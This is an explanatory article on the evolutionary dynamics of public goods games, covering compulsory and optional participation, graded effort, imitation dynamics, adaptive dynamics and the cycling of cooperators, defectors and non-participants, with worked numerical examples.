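# Public goods games with graded effort and optional participation: evolutionary dynamics

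## The public goods game and evolution by imitation

A public goods game models a joint project whose proceeds are shared equally among everyone in the group, including those who put nothing in. Economists run it in the laboratory with real money, and biologists use it for organisms that produce something their neighbours can also use. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, give as examples yeast cells that break down sugar outside their own walls, animals that hunt in groups, fisheries and the climate. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a large population when successful ones gain followers. In its standard public goods game, everyone has to take part, each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and contributions die out.

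The public goods game is more realistic if players can contribute any amount up to a maximum and can opt out in return for a small fixed income. *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2015) combines both changes in one model. Its results make sense only in comparison with the compulsory game, so we describe that game first.

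### One round with six players

*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) describes a typical laboratory round. An experimenter gives ten dollars to each of six players, who may put any part of it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among the six, regardless of what each contributed.

If all six players contribute their full ten dollars, the pool of 60 dollars triples to 180 and each player ends up with 30. If one player keeps the ten dollars while the other five contribute everything, the pool of 50 dollars triples to 150, so the five contributors end up with 25 dollars each and the free rider with 35. If that player contributes half instead, the payoff is 32.50, between the 30 dollars from contributing everything and the 35 from contributing nothing.

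The experimenter triples each dollar in the pool and splits the result six ways, so the contributor gets back 50 cents. Players are therefore 50 cents richer for every dollar they keep, whatever the others do. For example, a player who contributes all ten dollars alongside five free riders finishes with 5 dollars, while each free rider finishes with 15. If all six players care only about their own money, they will contribute nothing and each go home with ten dollars, when full contribution would have given them thirty. As Hauert and colleagues acknowledge, people in such experiments tend to contribute a lot, so zero contribution is a theoretical baseline and a poor description of how people play in the laboratory.

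### When another dollar pays for itself

Let effort, *c*, be the share of the maximum contribution that a player pays in, from 0 to 1. Let *r* be the return factor, the number by which the pool grows before the players divide it (3 in the example), and let *S* be the number of participants. Measured in units of a full contribution, a participant's net payoff is

payoff = (*r*/*S*) × (sum of all participants' efforts) − own effort.

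If one participant adds a unit of effort while the others stay as they are, that participant's share grows by *r*/*S* and the cost grows by 1. The marginal gain from effort is therefore

*r*/*S* − 1.

In the example it is 3/6 − 1, or minus 50 cents on the dollar.

Under compulsory participation, all *N* invited players take part, so *S* equals *N* and the marginal gain is *r*/*N* − 1. The game is a social dilemma when *r* lies between 1 and *N*. Each member of a group at full effort then earns *r* − 1, which is more than the zero they would earn if nobody made any effort, but each member loses by adding effort because *r* is below *N*. Zero effort by everyone is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing their effort alone. If *r* were larger than *N*, each player would gain by contributing, and there would be no dilemma.

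The whole subject rests on the fact that this sign depends on *S*. Keep the return factor at 3 and let players drop out of the group of six:

| Participants (*S*) | Contributor gets back, per dollar | Gain from one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 5 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 4 | $0.75 | −$0.25 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $1.50 | +$0.50 |

With two participants left, a selfish player does best by contributing everything, because the proceeds are shared among fewer people. A public goods game needs at least two players, so the net return on a player's own contribution can be positive only if *r* is greater than 2. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) derive the same condition in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*.

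Even when the sign is positive, free riders out-earn the contributors in their own group, because everyone in a group gets the same share and whoever paid in less finishes ahead by the difference. Contributors can come out ahead only on average, across many groups. For example, take *r* = 3 and a population split evenly between full contributors and free riders who meet in random pairs. Two contributors earn 2 each, and two free riders earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the free rider earns 1.5 and the contributor 0.5. The average contributor therefore earns 1.25 and the average free rider 0.75. This gap of 0.5, which is *r*/*S* − 1 with *S* = 2, arises because a contributor's group always has at least one contributor in it, while a free rider's group may have none. Hauert and McAvoy point out that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that goes one way inside every group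 goes the other way in the total.

Groups shrink when participation is optional. Hauert and colleagues took this option from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a hunter can join the party or catch a hare alone. In their model, a non-participant (a "loner" in the literature) receives a fixed exit payoff, σ, between 0 and *r* − 1, so staying out is better than joining a group in which nobody contributes and worse than joining one in which everybody does.

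All of this assumes that the proceeds grow in proportion to the contributions. Hauert and McAvoy think such linear public goods are probably the exception in nature. The linear game is still a useful benchmark because each player's incentive can be expressed as a single number.

### Copying whoever earns more

Players who calculate their best move will contribute nothing, and evolutionary game theory predicts the same outcome without assuming that they calculate. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in the 1970s by treating payoffs as reproductive success, so strategies spread when their carriers leave more offspring. In a cultural interpretation, which suits human groups better, strategies spread when people imitate those who do well.

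Sasaki and colleagues use a simple form of imitation. A randomly chosen player plays a game with randomly chosen partners, and a second player, the model, plays in a separately drawn group. If the model earned more, the first player copies the model's strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest difference the game allows. Otherwise, the first player keeps their strategy. With six players and a return factor of 3, the largest difference is 30 dollars, the gap between a free rider among five full contributors, who gains 25 dollars, and a lone contributor among five free riders, who loses 5. A player whose model earned 10 dollars more therefore switches with probability 1/3.

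In a large population this rule has a compact description. Suppose a share *f* of the players uses strategy A and the rest use B. A comparison can move a player from B to A only if a B player meets an A model, which happens with probability *f*(1 − *f*). A move from A to B needs an A player and a B model, and that has the same probability. When A did better the flow runs towards A in proportion to the gap, and when B did better it runs towards B in proportion to the gap. Add the two flows and only the average gap remains:

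rate of change of *f* = *f*(1 − *f*)(*P*_A − *P*_B)/Δ,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the average payoffs of the two strategies and Δ is the largest possible difference. Apart from the constant Δ, which only sets the speed, this is the replicator equation. Its general form, for any number of strategies, is that a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Biologists first proposed the equation in 1978 for populations that reproduce, and Karl Schlag later derived it from proportional imitation, according to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*.

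Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof along these lines. It covers games with any number of players, even when players compare payoffs from a single round, which depend partly on luck. The copying probability is a linear function of the payoff gap, so the average response depends only on the average gap, and the effects of luck average out. This step fails for nonlinear rules. The popular Fermi rule, an S-shaped function under which players sometimes copy someone who did worse, does not yield the replicator equation in Fontanari's setting.

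Imitation can lead to the replicator equation even when players sometimes copy someone who earns less. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) showed this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* for a rule under which players switch with probability one half, plus or minus an amount proportional to the payoff gap. Deviations from the equation shrink in inverse proportion to population size.

In the compulsory game, let A be full effort and B zero effort. A's average payoff minus B's is *r*/*N* − 1 at every mixture. This is negative when *r* < *N*, so the share of contributors then falls from any starting point short of 100 percent. With six players and a return factor of 3, a population that starts with 90 percent contributors falls to 50 percent after each player has made about 13 comparisons, and to 10 percent after about 26.

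### Rare variants in a uniform population

Imitation can only spread strategies that some player already uses. New effort levels come from exploration, which means small random changes in a player's traits, similar to mutation in biology. When these changes are rare and small, adaptive dynamics is a convenient way to follow how graded effort evolves. In this method, one slightly different player enters a uniform population, in which everyone has the same traits. If that player's strategy spreads and takes over, the process repeats from the new uniform population.

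Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, define invasion fitness as the expected growth rate of a rare mutant. Under the replicator equation, this is the mutant's payoff minus the population's average payoff. The mutant has to be rare so that it meets only ordinary members of the population and does not affect what they earn.

In the compulsory game, let everyone make effort *x* and let the variant make effort *y*. The variant plays with *N* − 1 others at effort *x*, so it earns (*r*/*N*)[(*N* − 1)*x* + *y*] − *y*. Everyone else earns (*r* − 1)*x*. Subtracting gives

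invasion fitness = (*r*/*N* − 1)(*y* − *x*).

The first factor is negative whenever *r* is below *N*, so the product is positive, and the variant invades, exactly when *y* is below *x*. If six players each give eight dollars and one of them cuts this to seven, that player nets $16.50 instead of $16. The half-dollar advantage stays the same as the variant spreads, because the payoff gap between two effort levels does not depend on the mixture. The lower effort therefore takes over completely, and then a still lower one replaces it.

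The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness at the population's own trait value, and it gives the direction in which a uniform population moves. Here it equals *r*/*N* − 1 at every effort level. It is never zero, so the population cannot settle at an intermediate effort, and effort falls to zero. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that effort also goes to its minimum or maximum when players are on a network and returns are linear.

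A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare variant can invade once everyone uses it. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the idea in 1973. Zero effort is evolutionarily stable in the compulsory game, since any variant has positive effort and therefore negative invasion fitness. A stable strategy need not give the highest payoff. Players earn nothing when everyone is at zero effort, but each would earn *r* − 1 if everyone were at full effort. A population may also never reach a stable strategy. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) treats resistance to invasion and attainability by small steps as separate properties, and a strategy can have either one without the other.

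Evolutionary branching occurs at a trait value that the population evolves toward but that variants can invade once the population reaches it. The selection gradient is zero at that value and invasion fitness is at a minimum, so variants on both sides do better than the resident type. Two types then coexist, one slightly above the value and one slightly below. Only variants outside this pair can invade, and each one that does displaces the type now in the middle, so the remaining two move further apart. In a contribution game, the result is a population of high and low contributors descended from a single intermediate type.

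The linear compulsory game cannot branch in this way because its invasion fitness is a straight line in the variant's effort. The slope is zero only when *r* = *N*, where every variant earns the same as the population and effort drifts randomly. Brännström and colleagues describe this flatness as a degeneracy of models whose invasion fitness is linear in the variant's trait, and it also occurs in the model of Sasaki and colleagues.

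In the compulsory game, contributions fall to zero whether effort is graded or fixed. With graded effort they shrink in small steps, while with two fixed types free riders replace full contributors. If players can opt out, fewer take part when the game goes badly, so *S* falls and *r*/*S* − 1 can become positive. With three fixed types, this leads to cycles in which the types replace one another. With graded effort, the participation rate evolves as a second trait.

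## The benchmark with three fixed strategies

The simplest game with optional participation has three types of player. Cooperators join and contribute the full amount, defectors join and contribute nothing, and non-participants stay out and receive the exit payoff σ. Hauert and colleagues solved this game in 2001. Cooperation survives in it, whereas it dies out when participation is compulsory. However, the three types keep replacing one another, and in the long run nobody earns more than a player who always stays out.

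Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants in a large population. From time to time, *N* randomly chosen players are invited to a game, and the cooperators and defectors among them accept without knowing who else will join. If *S* players join and *m* of them are cooperators, each defector earns *rm*/*S* and each cooperator earns *rm*/*S* − 1. If only one player joins, there is no game and that player earns σ. Types spread by proportional imitation, so the replicator equation describes how their shares change.

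Each strategy can spread when a different one is common. When most players cooperate, defecting gives the highest payoff. When most defect, staying out does, because σ is greater than the zero payoff in a group of defectors. When most stay out, cooperating does, but only if the return factor is high enough.

### When defecting stops paying

In a group of *S*, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 − *r*/*S*, the contribution saved minus the return lost. The defector's advantage, *F*(*z*), is the average of this gain over all possible group sizes.

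The average has two parts. The saving of 1 counts only if there is a game, meaning that at least one of the other *N* − 1 invited players joins, which has probability 1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹. The lost return is *r* times the average of 1/*S*. To find that average, imagine that everyone who joins splits a dollar equally. The players who received invitations collect 1 − *z*ᴺ dollars between them on average, because the dollar stays on the table only if all *N* stay out. Each invited player therefore expects (1 − *z*ᴺ)/*N*. Only those who join get anything, and they do so with probability 1 − *z*, so a player who joins expects (1 − *z*ᴺ)/(*N*(1 − *z*)). This figure includes the case in which the player is alone and keeps the whole dollar, which has probability *z*ᴺ⁻¹ and has to come out again because no game takes place. Putting the parts together gives

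*F*(*z*) = (1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹) − *r*[(1 − *z*ᴺ)/(*N*(1 − *z*)) − *z*ᴺ⁻¹]

= 1 + (*r* − 1)*z*ᴺ⁻¹ − *r*(1 − *z*ᴺ)/(*N*(1 − *z*)).

Defectors earn more than cooperators on average when *F* is positive and less when it is negative. *F* does not depend on σ or on the mix of cooperators and defectors, so the composition of the population affects it only through the share of players who stay out.

With *N* = 5 and *r* = 3, the defector's advantage is 0.40 when everyone joins, 0.21 when a quarter stay out, −0.04 when half stay out and −0.20 when three quarters do. It returns to zero as *z* approaches 1, because games rarely take place.

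If *r* is 2 or less, 1 − *r*/*S* is never negative and is positive in every group larger than two, so *F* is positive at every *z* below 1. If *r* is greater than 2, *F* is positive at *z* = 0, where it equals 1 − *r*/*N*, and negative just below *z* = 1, where nearly every game is between two players, so it must cross zero in between. Hauert and colleagues prove that it does so only once by showing that (1 − *z*)*F*(*z*), which has the same sign as *F*, has at most one inflection point. The crossing point, *ẑ*, is about 0.461 for *N* = 5 and *r* = 3.

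### Closed loops

The dynamics are easier to follow with two variables: *z*, and the share of cooperators among participants, *f* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). In these variables the replicator equation becomes

rate of change of *f* = −*f*(1 − *f*)*F*(*z*)

rate of change of *z* = *z*(1 − *z*)(1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹)[σ − (*r* − 1)*f*].

The bracket in the second line compares staying out with joining. Members of a group earn (*r* − 1)*f* each on average, so the number of non-participants falls when this exceeds σ and rises when it is below σ. The factor 1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that a player who joins finds a partner.

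Whether *f* rises or falls depends only on *z*, and vice versa. Both stay constant at the balance point, *Q*, where *z* = *ẑ* and *f* = σ/(*r* − 1). With *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1, about 46 percent of the population stay out at *Q* and half of the participants cooperate, so about 27 percent of the population cooperate and 27 percent defect.

A population that starts elsewhere circles around *Q* and comes back to its starting point. Hauert and colleagues prove this by finding a quantity that never changes along the way:

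*H* = σ ln *f* + (*r* − 1 − σ) ln(1 − *f*) + *K*(*z*),

where *K* is a function whose slope is *F*(*z*)/[*z*(1 − *z*)(1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹)]. As the population moves, the part of *H* that depends on *f* changes at the rate −*F*(*z*)[σ − (*r* − 1)*f*], and *K* changes at exactly the opposite rate, so the sum stays constant. If *r* is greater than 2, *H* has a single peak at *Q* and falls without limit towards every edge of the square on which *f* and *z* lie. It resembles the height of a hill, and a population walks around the hill along one contour line. Since these contour lines are closed, every population that contains all three types repeats the same cycle forever. Mathematicians call a point like *Q* a centre.

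The size of the cycle depends on where the population starts. In the example, if 45 percent of players cooperate, 45 percent defect and 10 percent stay out at the start, groups are large, so defectors gain on cooperators. The share of cooperators among participants drops from 50 to 21 percent, and joining becomes so unattractive that 85 percent of players end up staying out. In the small groups that remain, cooperators do better than defectors and recover to 79 percent of participants. This draws others back into the game until only 10 percent are staying out, and the cycle begins again.

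### A higher return favours defectors

At the balance point, the share of cooperators among participants is σ/(*r* − 1), so it falls when the return factor *r* rises. Joining and staying out must yield the same payoff there, σ. When contributions are more productive, participants can earn σ with fewer cooperators among them, so the game can include more free riders before people start to leave.

The formulas above give these balance points:

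| Sample size (*N*) | Return factor (*r*) | Exit payoff (σ) | Cooperators among participants | Cooperate | Defect | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 67% | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 33% | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 40% | 13% | 46% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 12% | 12% | 76% |

Raising *r* from 3 to 4 brings many more people into the game, but nearly all of them are defectors. Raising *r* from 2.5 to 3 increases the number of cooperators in the population, although their share among participants still falls. A larger exit payoff leaves participation unchanged and replaces defectors with cooperators. A larger sample reduces participation without changing the mix among those who join. Hauert and colleagues therefore recommend a higher exit payoff or smaller groups, rather than a higher return, to promote cooperation.

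The pattern no longer holds at *r* = *N*, where the social dilemma disappears. If everyone joins, cooperators and defectors earn the same, and their shares drift at random. Whenever a few non-participants appear and cooperators are common enough, the non-participants die out and leave slightly more cooperators than before. Many repetitions of this bring the population close to full cooperation.

### Everyone earns the exit payoff

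Over a full cycle, the average payoff in the population equals σ. The share of non-participants grows at the rate σ minus the population's average payoff, and since this share returns to its starting value, its growth rate averages zero. The shares of cooperators and defectors also return to their starting values, so these two types also earn σ on average over the cycle. In the example, the population's average payoff is about 1.30 when cooperators peak at 79 percent of participants and about 0.70 when they are at their low of 21 percent.

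Players in the compulsory game end up earning nothing, so those who can opt out are better off by σ. But they would also earn σ by never playing, while a population of cooperators would earn *r* − 1, or 2 in the example. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, compare this to the Red Queen's country in Lewis Carroll's story, where one has to run just to stay in place.

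The 2002 paper also states that each type's average share over time equals its share at *Q*. The fuller derivation from 2001 supports this only for the ratio of cooperators to defectors, which averages out to the ratio at *Q* on every loop. In Hauert and colleagues' numerical calculations, the average share of non-participants is higher on wider loops and approaches 100 percent on the widest. They suggest that this is because change is very slow when almost everyone stays out, so a population whose loop passes near that state spends most of its time there.

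### Return factors of 2 or less

If *r* is at most 2, defectors always do better than cooperators, so the share of cooperators among participants can only fall. There is no balance point, and every mixed population ends up with everyone staying out.

Cooperation can still spread for a while before everyone stays out. With *r* = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, participants earn more on average than those who stay out as long as more than 62.5 percent of participants cooperate. Suppose nearly everyone is staying out, and nine in ten of the few participants are cooperators. These participants earn about 0.72 per game on average, against 0.5 outside, so others copy them and participation grows. Meanwhile, the defectors' share of participants rises, and once the cooperators' share falls below 62.5 percent, players leave again. Cooperation can then spread again only if a random shock brings in a new group made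 up mostly of cooperators. The population therefore always returns to the state in which everyone stays out, but a tiny disturbance can take it away from that state for a long time.

### Why the loops are fragile

Hauert and colleagues call their model "highly degenerate", meaning that a small change to the equations would normally destroy several of its features, including the closed loops. In most models with this kind of cycle, the population spirals either in towards the balance point or out towards the edges, and there is no conserved quantity like *H*.

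One can normally tell how a rare type fares near a uniform state from its initial growth rate. Near the state in which everyone stays out, however, that rate is zero for both cooperators and defectors, since a lone participant finds no partner and earns σ like everyone else. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains that one therefore cannot predict whether cycles grow or shrink by comparing the rates at which the population approaches and leaves each uniform state, as one can in ordinary rock–paper–scissors games with linear payoffs. The number of Nash equilibria is also atypical. Games normally have an odd number, but this one has two when *r* is above 2, namely *Q* and the state in which everyone stays out.

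The loops appear for every *r* between 2 and *N* and every permitted σ, but they depend on how players learn. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, compared proportional imitation with two other rules. If players always copy a model who earned more, however small the difference, *Q* can attract or repel the population, depending on the parameters. If players instead switch to whatever strategy is best at the moment, the swings die down and the population settles at *Q*. A population that starts with nearly all defectors, however, first reaches a state where everyone stays out, and remains there until a random shock moves it. The types succeed one another in the same order under all three rules. The 2002 paper's claim that its results are "extremely robust" is right about that order and about the survival of cooperation, but not about the size of the swings.

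### Finite populations

If the population is finite, chance moves it from one loop to another, and nothing pushes it back. Traulsen and Hauert calculated this effect for a rock–paper–scissors game that also has closed loops in an infinite population and in which the winner gains as much as the loser loses. In a finite population, the average step leads outwards by an amount inversely proportional to the square of the population size. The optional public goods game behaves similarly. In simulations on Hauert's website, EvoLudo, the swings grow until two of the three types have disappeared.

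Without exploration, the survivors would then stay uniform forever. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, let players occasionally try one of the other types at random, but so rarely that each newcomer has either taken over or vanished before the next one appears. Players copy any model who earned more and toss a coin if the payoffs are equal. The population is then nearly always uniform and jumps from one type to the next:

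- If everyone cooperates, a defector takes over for certain and a non-participant fails. Half of all newcomers are defectors, so half of them succeed.
- If everyone defects, a non-participant takes over and a cooperator fails, so again half succeed.
- If everyone stays out, a single cooperator has nobody to play with and earns the same as the rest. Half the time someone copies this player before the type dies out, and the resulting pair earns more than the others and takes over. A defector always fails, so only a quarter of newcomers succeed.

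The population therefore takes twice as long to leave the state where everyone stays out as to leave either of the other two states. It spends half its time there, a quarter with everyone cooperating and a quarter with everyone defecting. In the compulsory game, it would spend practically all its time with everyone defecting.

These proportions are the same for any *r* below *N* and any σ between 0 and *r* − 1, so they hold even when *r* is 2 or less. Cooperators need *r* above 2 to beat defectors in small groups, but when exploration is this rare, at most two types are present at once, so cooperators meet no defectors while taking over a population of non-participants.

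The proportions change when copying is less strict. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) studied 100 players with *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1 who choose whom to copy at random, with players who have higher payoffs more likely to be chosen. The population spends 39 percent of its time cooperating, 13 percent defecting and 48 percent staying out. Defection is the shortest phase because it is the easiest to end. A lone non-participant has a 25 percent chance of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 8 percent for a lone defector among cooperators and 7 percent for a lone cooperator among non-participants.

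Such rare exploration is more realistic for genetic mutation than for people trying new strategies. For 100 players, the calculation assumes a rate far below one in 10,000 per update, although Hauert and colleagues found in simulations that it stays accurate up to about one in 100. Traulsen and colleagues consider rates above 10 percent plausible for humans, partly because about 20 percent of players cooperate in compulsory experiments where defecting earns more. When exploration is frequent, all three types are present at once, so a calculation based on uniform populations no longer works. Traulsen and colleagues instead use simulations and a Fokker–Planck equation, which approximates how the probabilities of the possible mixes of types change over time. In the three-type simulations of Hauert and colleagues, defectors do worst, and cooperators and non-participants do about equally well.

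## Writing down a game with graded effort and optional participation

Players in the three-type game contribute everything, contribute nothing or never join. To allow behaviour in between, a modeller has to replace the types with numbers, then decide how players come to join, what a player who turns up alone earns, and whether those who stay out affect the others. Some of these decisions determine whether cooperation survives, even when the return factor stays the same.

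### A strategy made of two numbers

Sasaki and colleagues describe each player by a pair (*c*, *p*), where *c* is effort and *p* is the participation rate. *N* randomly chosen players receive an invitation. Each joins with probability *p*, without knowing who else will, and those who join contribute *c*. If at least two players join, they share the multiplied pool equally, as in the basic game, and everyone who stays out earns σ. With *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1, suppose three players join with efforts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their pool of 1.5 grows to 4.5, each receives 1.5, and they net 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. On average they earn 1, the same as each of the two who stayed out.

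In *Evolution of cooperation in public goods games with probabilistic participation* (2008), Sasaki, Okada and Unemi justify graded participation as a way of spreading risk. A joint project is profitable but uncertain, so people may prefer to join some of the time instead of always or never.

In this notation, a cooperator is (1, 1) and a defector is (0, 1). A non-participant is any pair with *p* = 0, because the effort of someone who never joins affects nobody's payoff. Imitation therefore cannot favour one effort level over another among non-participants, and their effort drifts at random. As a result, average effort in a simulation can rise while hardly anyone is playing, unless the average gives more weight to players who join more often.

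A player also contributes the same *c* whether one other player joins or four. If *r* is 3 and only one other player has joined, a selfish player who knew this would contribute everything, so a model in which players know the group size before they contribute is a different game.

As in the three-type game, the exit payoff σ must lie between 0 and *r* − 1. If all participants make effort *c*, each earns (*r* − 1)*c*, so participating is better than staying out only if *c* is above σ/(*r* − 1). The bounds on σ keep this threshold between 0 and 1.

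Varying *r* with σ fixed can easily cross the upper bound by accident. Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, simulated the three-type game with σ = 1 and return factors from 1 to 10. Everyone ended up staying out when *r* was 2 or less. At those values σ is at least *r* − 1, so even a group of full contributors earns no more than people who stay out. Setting σ to a fixed fraction of *r* − 1 would have tested how cooperation fares at low return factors when joining a group of full contributors earns more than staying out.

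### Joining with a fixed probability

Sasaki, Okada and Unemi (2007), in *Probabilistic participation in public goods games*, kept effort all-or-nothing but gave cooperators and defectors their own participation rates. When two such strategies compete, there are four possible outcomes. One may take over from any starting mixture, the two may coexist in stable proportions, the winner may depend on which was more common at the start, or neither may have an advantage. Sasaki and colleagues later proved that the same four outcomes cover any two pairs (*c*, *p*). Their formula gives these examples for *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1:

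| Cooperators join | Defectors join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | Defectors take over |
| 40% | 40% | Cooperators take over |
| 40% | 80% | Both persist, with about 67% cooperators |
| 80% | 40% | Cooperators win if they start above about 33%, otherwise defectors win |
| 54% | 54% | Neither has an advantage |

When cooperators and defectors join equally often, only group size matters, and cooperators win if groups are small enough. When the rates differ, the share of cooperators matters too, because joining gives a higher payoff when cooperators are more common, and the type that joins more often benefits more from this. If defectors join more often, they gain whenever cooperators become common, so the population settles into a stable mix. If cooperators join more often, their advantage grows as they become more common.

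Ginsberg and Fu (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, gave every player the same probability of missing the game, for reasons such as illness or a flooded road. Cooperators and defectors then receive σ equally often, so σ does not affect which type wins. Cooperation spreads if the return factor exceeds a threshold. In a large population, this threshold falls from *N* when nobody misses the game towards 2 when nearly everybody does. For *N* = 5, it is 3.79 if players miss a quarter of games, 2.88 if they miss half and 2.33 if they miss three quarters.

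The formula for the threshold simplifies to the average number of participants in the games that take place. If each of the five players misses half of the games, this average is 2.88. It is higher than 2.5, the average number who turn up, because no game takes place when one player or nobody turns up. The threshold is higher in small populations. In a population of ten with five invited, *r* would have to exceed 9 for cooperation to spread if nobody ever missed a game.

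Cooperators can win in this model simply because groups are smaller, even though nobody leaves to escape free riders. The model does not include the feedback in which players join less when effort falls.

Ginsberg and Fu also let participation and cooperation evolve together, but only in games with two invited players. Any game that takes place then has exactly two participants, so opting out cannot make groups smaller. If *r* is below 2, cooperation always loses to defection among those who play, and if *r* is well above 2, there is no dilemma. A model with *N* = 2 therefore leaves out the main way optional participation helps cooperators.

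### Joining on a condition

Players may also join only when the group has few enough defectors. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) adds "tolerant" players to the three types. A tolerant player counts the defectors in a group of five, contributes if there are fewer than a personal limit, and otherwise stays out and receives σ. Limits range from 0 to 4, so there are eight strategies in all. Tolerant players pay an inspection cost to identify the defectors, whether or not they join.

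Szolnoki and Perc mainly study players on a lattice, but they also simulate 10 million players in random groups. In these simulations, only one level of tolerance survives, sometimes alongside ordinary cooperators and defectors. That level is lower when the return factor is lower, because a poor return cannot make up for many free riders. If inspection costs too much, all tolerant players die out. Even in a population of this size, runs with identical settings sometimes ended differently, so a single run is weak evidence. Szolnoki and Perc therefore repeated each setting 100 times and reported the most common result.

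The condition can also depend on the past. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), players meet for many rounds and use the outcome of the previous round to decide whether to cooperate, defect or opt out. Such strategies require memory and a stable group, whereas the (*c*, *p*) model works among strangers.

*The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulates players who look at the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to join. Cooperation lasted when every member had to approve a newcomer but not when anyone could join, so more information does not guarantee more cooperation. In a model that combines optional participation with exclusion, it would be a mistake to credit the option to stay out with the effect of exclusion.

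### Turning up alone

When participation is random, sometimes only one player joins. Sasaki and colleagues treat this player as a non-participant who earns σ, as Hauert and colleagues did in the three-type game. Sasaki and colleagues also analyse a version in which a lone participant keeps the whole return on their own effort and earns (*r* − 1)*c*. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, a single contribution does not grow.

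Which rule applies matters most when everyone stays out, since any newcomer is then alone. With *r* = 3 and σ = 1, a newcomer who makes full effort fares as follows:

| Rule for a lone participant | Newcomer earns | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a non-participant | 1 | Equal |
| Plays alone | 2 | Better |
| Contribution does not grow | 0 | Worse |

If lone participants earn σ, a newcomer to a population with *p* = 0 earns the same as everyone else. Every state in which nobody joins is therefore an equilibrium, whatever effort the players would make if they joined. If lone participants instead play the game alone, a newcomer whose effort is above σ/(*r* − 1) does better than everyone else, so none of these states is a Nash equilibrium. In that case, the selection gradient pushes participation up or down along the line *p* = 0, except where effort equals σ/(*r* − 1).

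The stand-alone rule also removes the requirement that *r* be greater than 2, since that requirement exists only because a game needs two players. Someone who plays alone gets back *r*, which is more than 1 whenever the project is worthwhile. The balance point *Q* therefore exists for every *r* between 1 and *N*. For *N* = 5, *r* = 1.8 and σ = 0.4, it lies at an effort of 0.5 and a participation rate of about 0.30. If lone participants earn σ instead, there is no balance point at these values and participation falls to zero. Sasaki and colleagues say their results still hold under the stand-alone rule, but by their own calculation this is true only for *r* above 2.

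The rule that lone participants earn σ suits a hunt that takes two people, but not a shared ditch, where a farmer who clears it alone still gets the water. A paper's formulas should match the rule stated in its text. The payoff formula of Stock and colleagues makes no exception for lone participants, so a lone cooperator earns *r* − 1 and a lone defector earns nothing.

### When staying out affects the others

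In the models so far, people who stay out neither help nor harm those who join. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) drops this assumption. Its example is a bridge between two villages. People who cross by boat instead might still help to maintain the bridge, or they might damage it. In the model, each non-participant adds β to what the participants share, and β can be negative. The players are the three fixed types, with *N* = 5 and *r* = 3.

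If β is zero, this is the standard game with its endless cycles. If β is positive but not too large compared with σ, the population settles at a stable mixture of all three types. The equations for the standard game show why. Khatun and colleagues' payoffs change the equation for the share of non-participants, *z*, to

rate of change of *z* = *z*(1 − *z*)(1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹)[σ − (*r* − 1)*f* − β*z*/(1 − *z*)],

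where *f* is again the share of cooperators among participants. The last term is new. In the standard game, whether *z* rises or falls depends only on *f*, so nothing dampens the swings. With a positive β, joining becomes more attractive as more people stay out, and each swing is smaller than the last. With a negative β, the swings grow.

Help from non-participants also makes cooperation rarer. At the balance point, the share of cooperators among participants is [σ − β*ẑ*/(1 − *ẑ*)]/(*r* − 1), where *ẑ*, the share of players who stay out, is still 0.461. With σ = 0.5, raising β from 0 to 0.2 lowers the share of cooperators from 25 to 16 percent. As with a higher return factor, participants can earn σ with fewer cooperators among them. Khatun and colleagues say that cooperation generally disappears once β exceeds σ. In their equations, the limit is slightly higher, about 1.17σ, because cooperators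 start to gain on defectors once 46 percent of players stay out, not 50.

The lone participant's payoff is a problem here too. In the paper's text, this player earns only σ, but in the equations the player also receives β from each of the other four. A single defector can therefore invade a population of non-participants at any positive β under the equations, but only if β exceeds two thirds of σ under the text's rule. The balance point is stable in both cases.

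When non-participants do damage, cooperation dies out if exploration is very rare. At a higher exploration rate of 0.01, it survives slight damage. For example, the cycles continue with σ = 0.8 and β = −0.05. Cooperation never survives if staying out costs players money.

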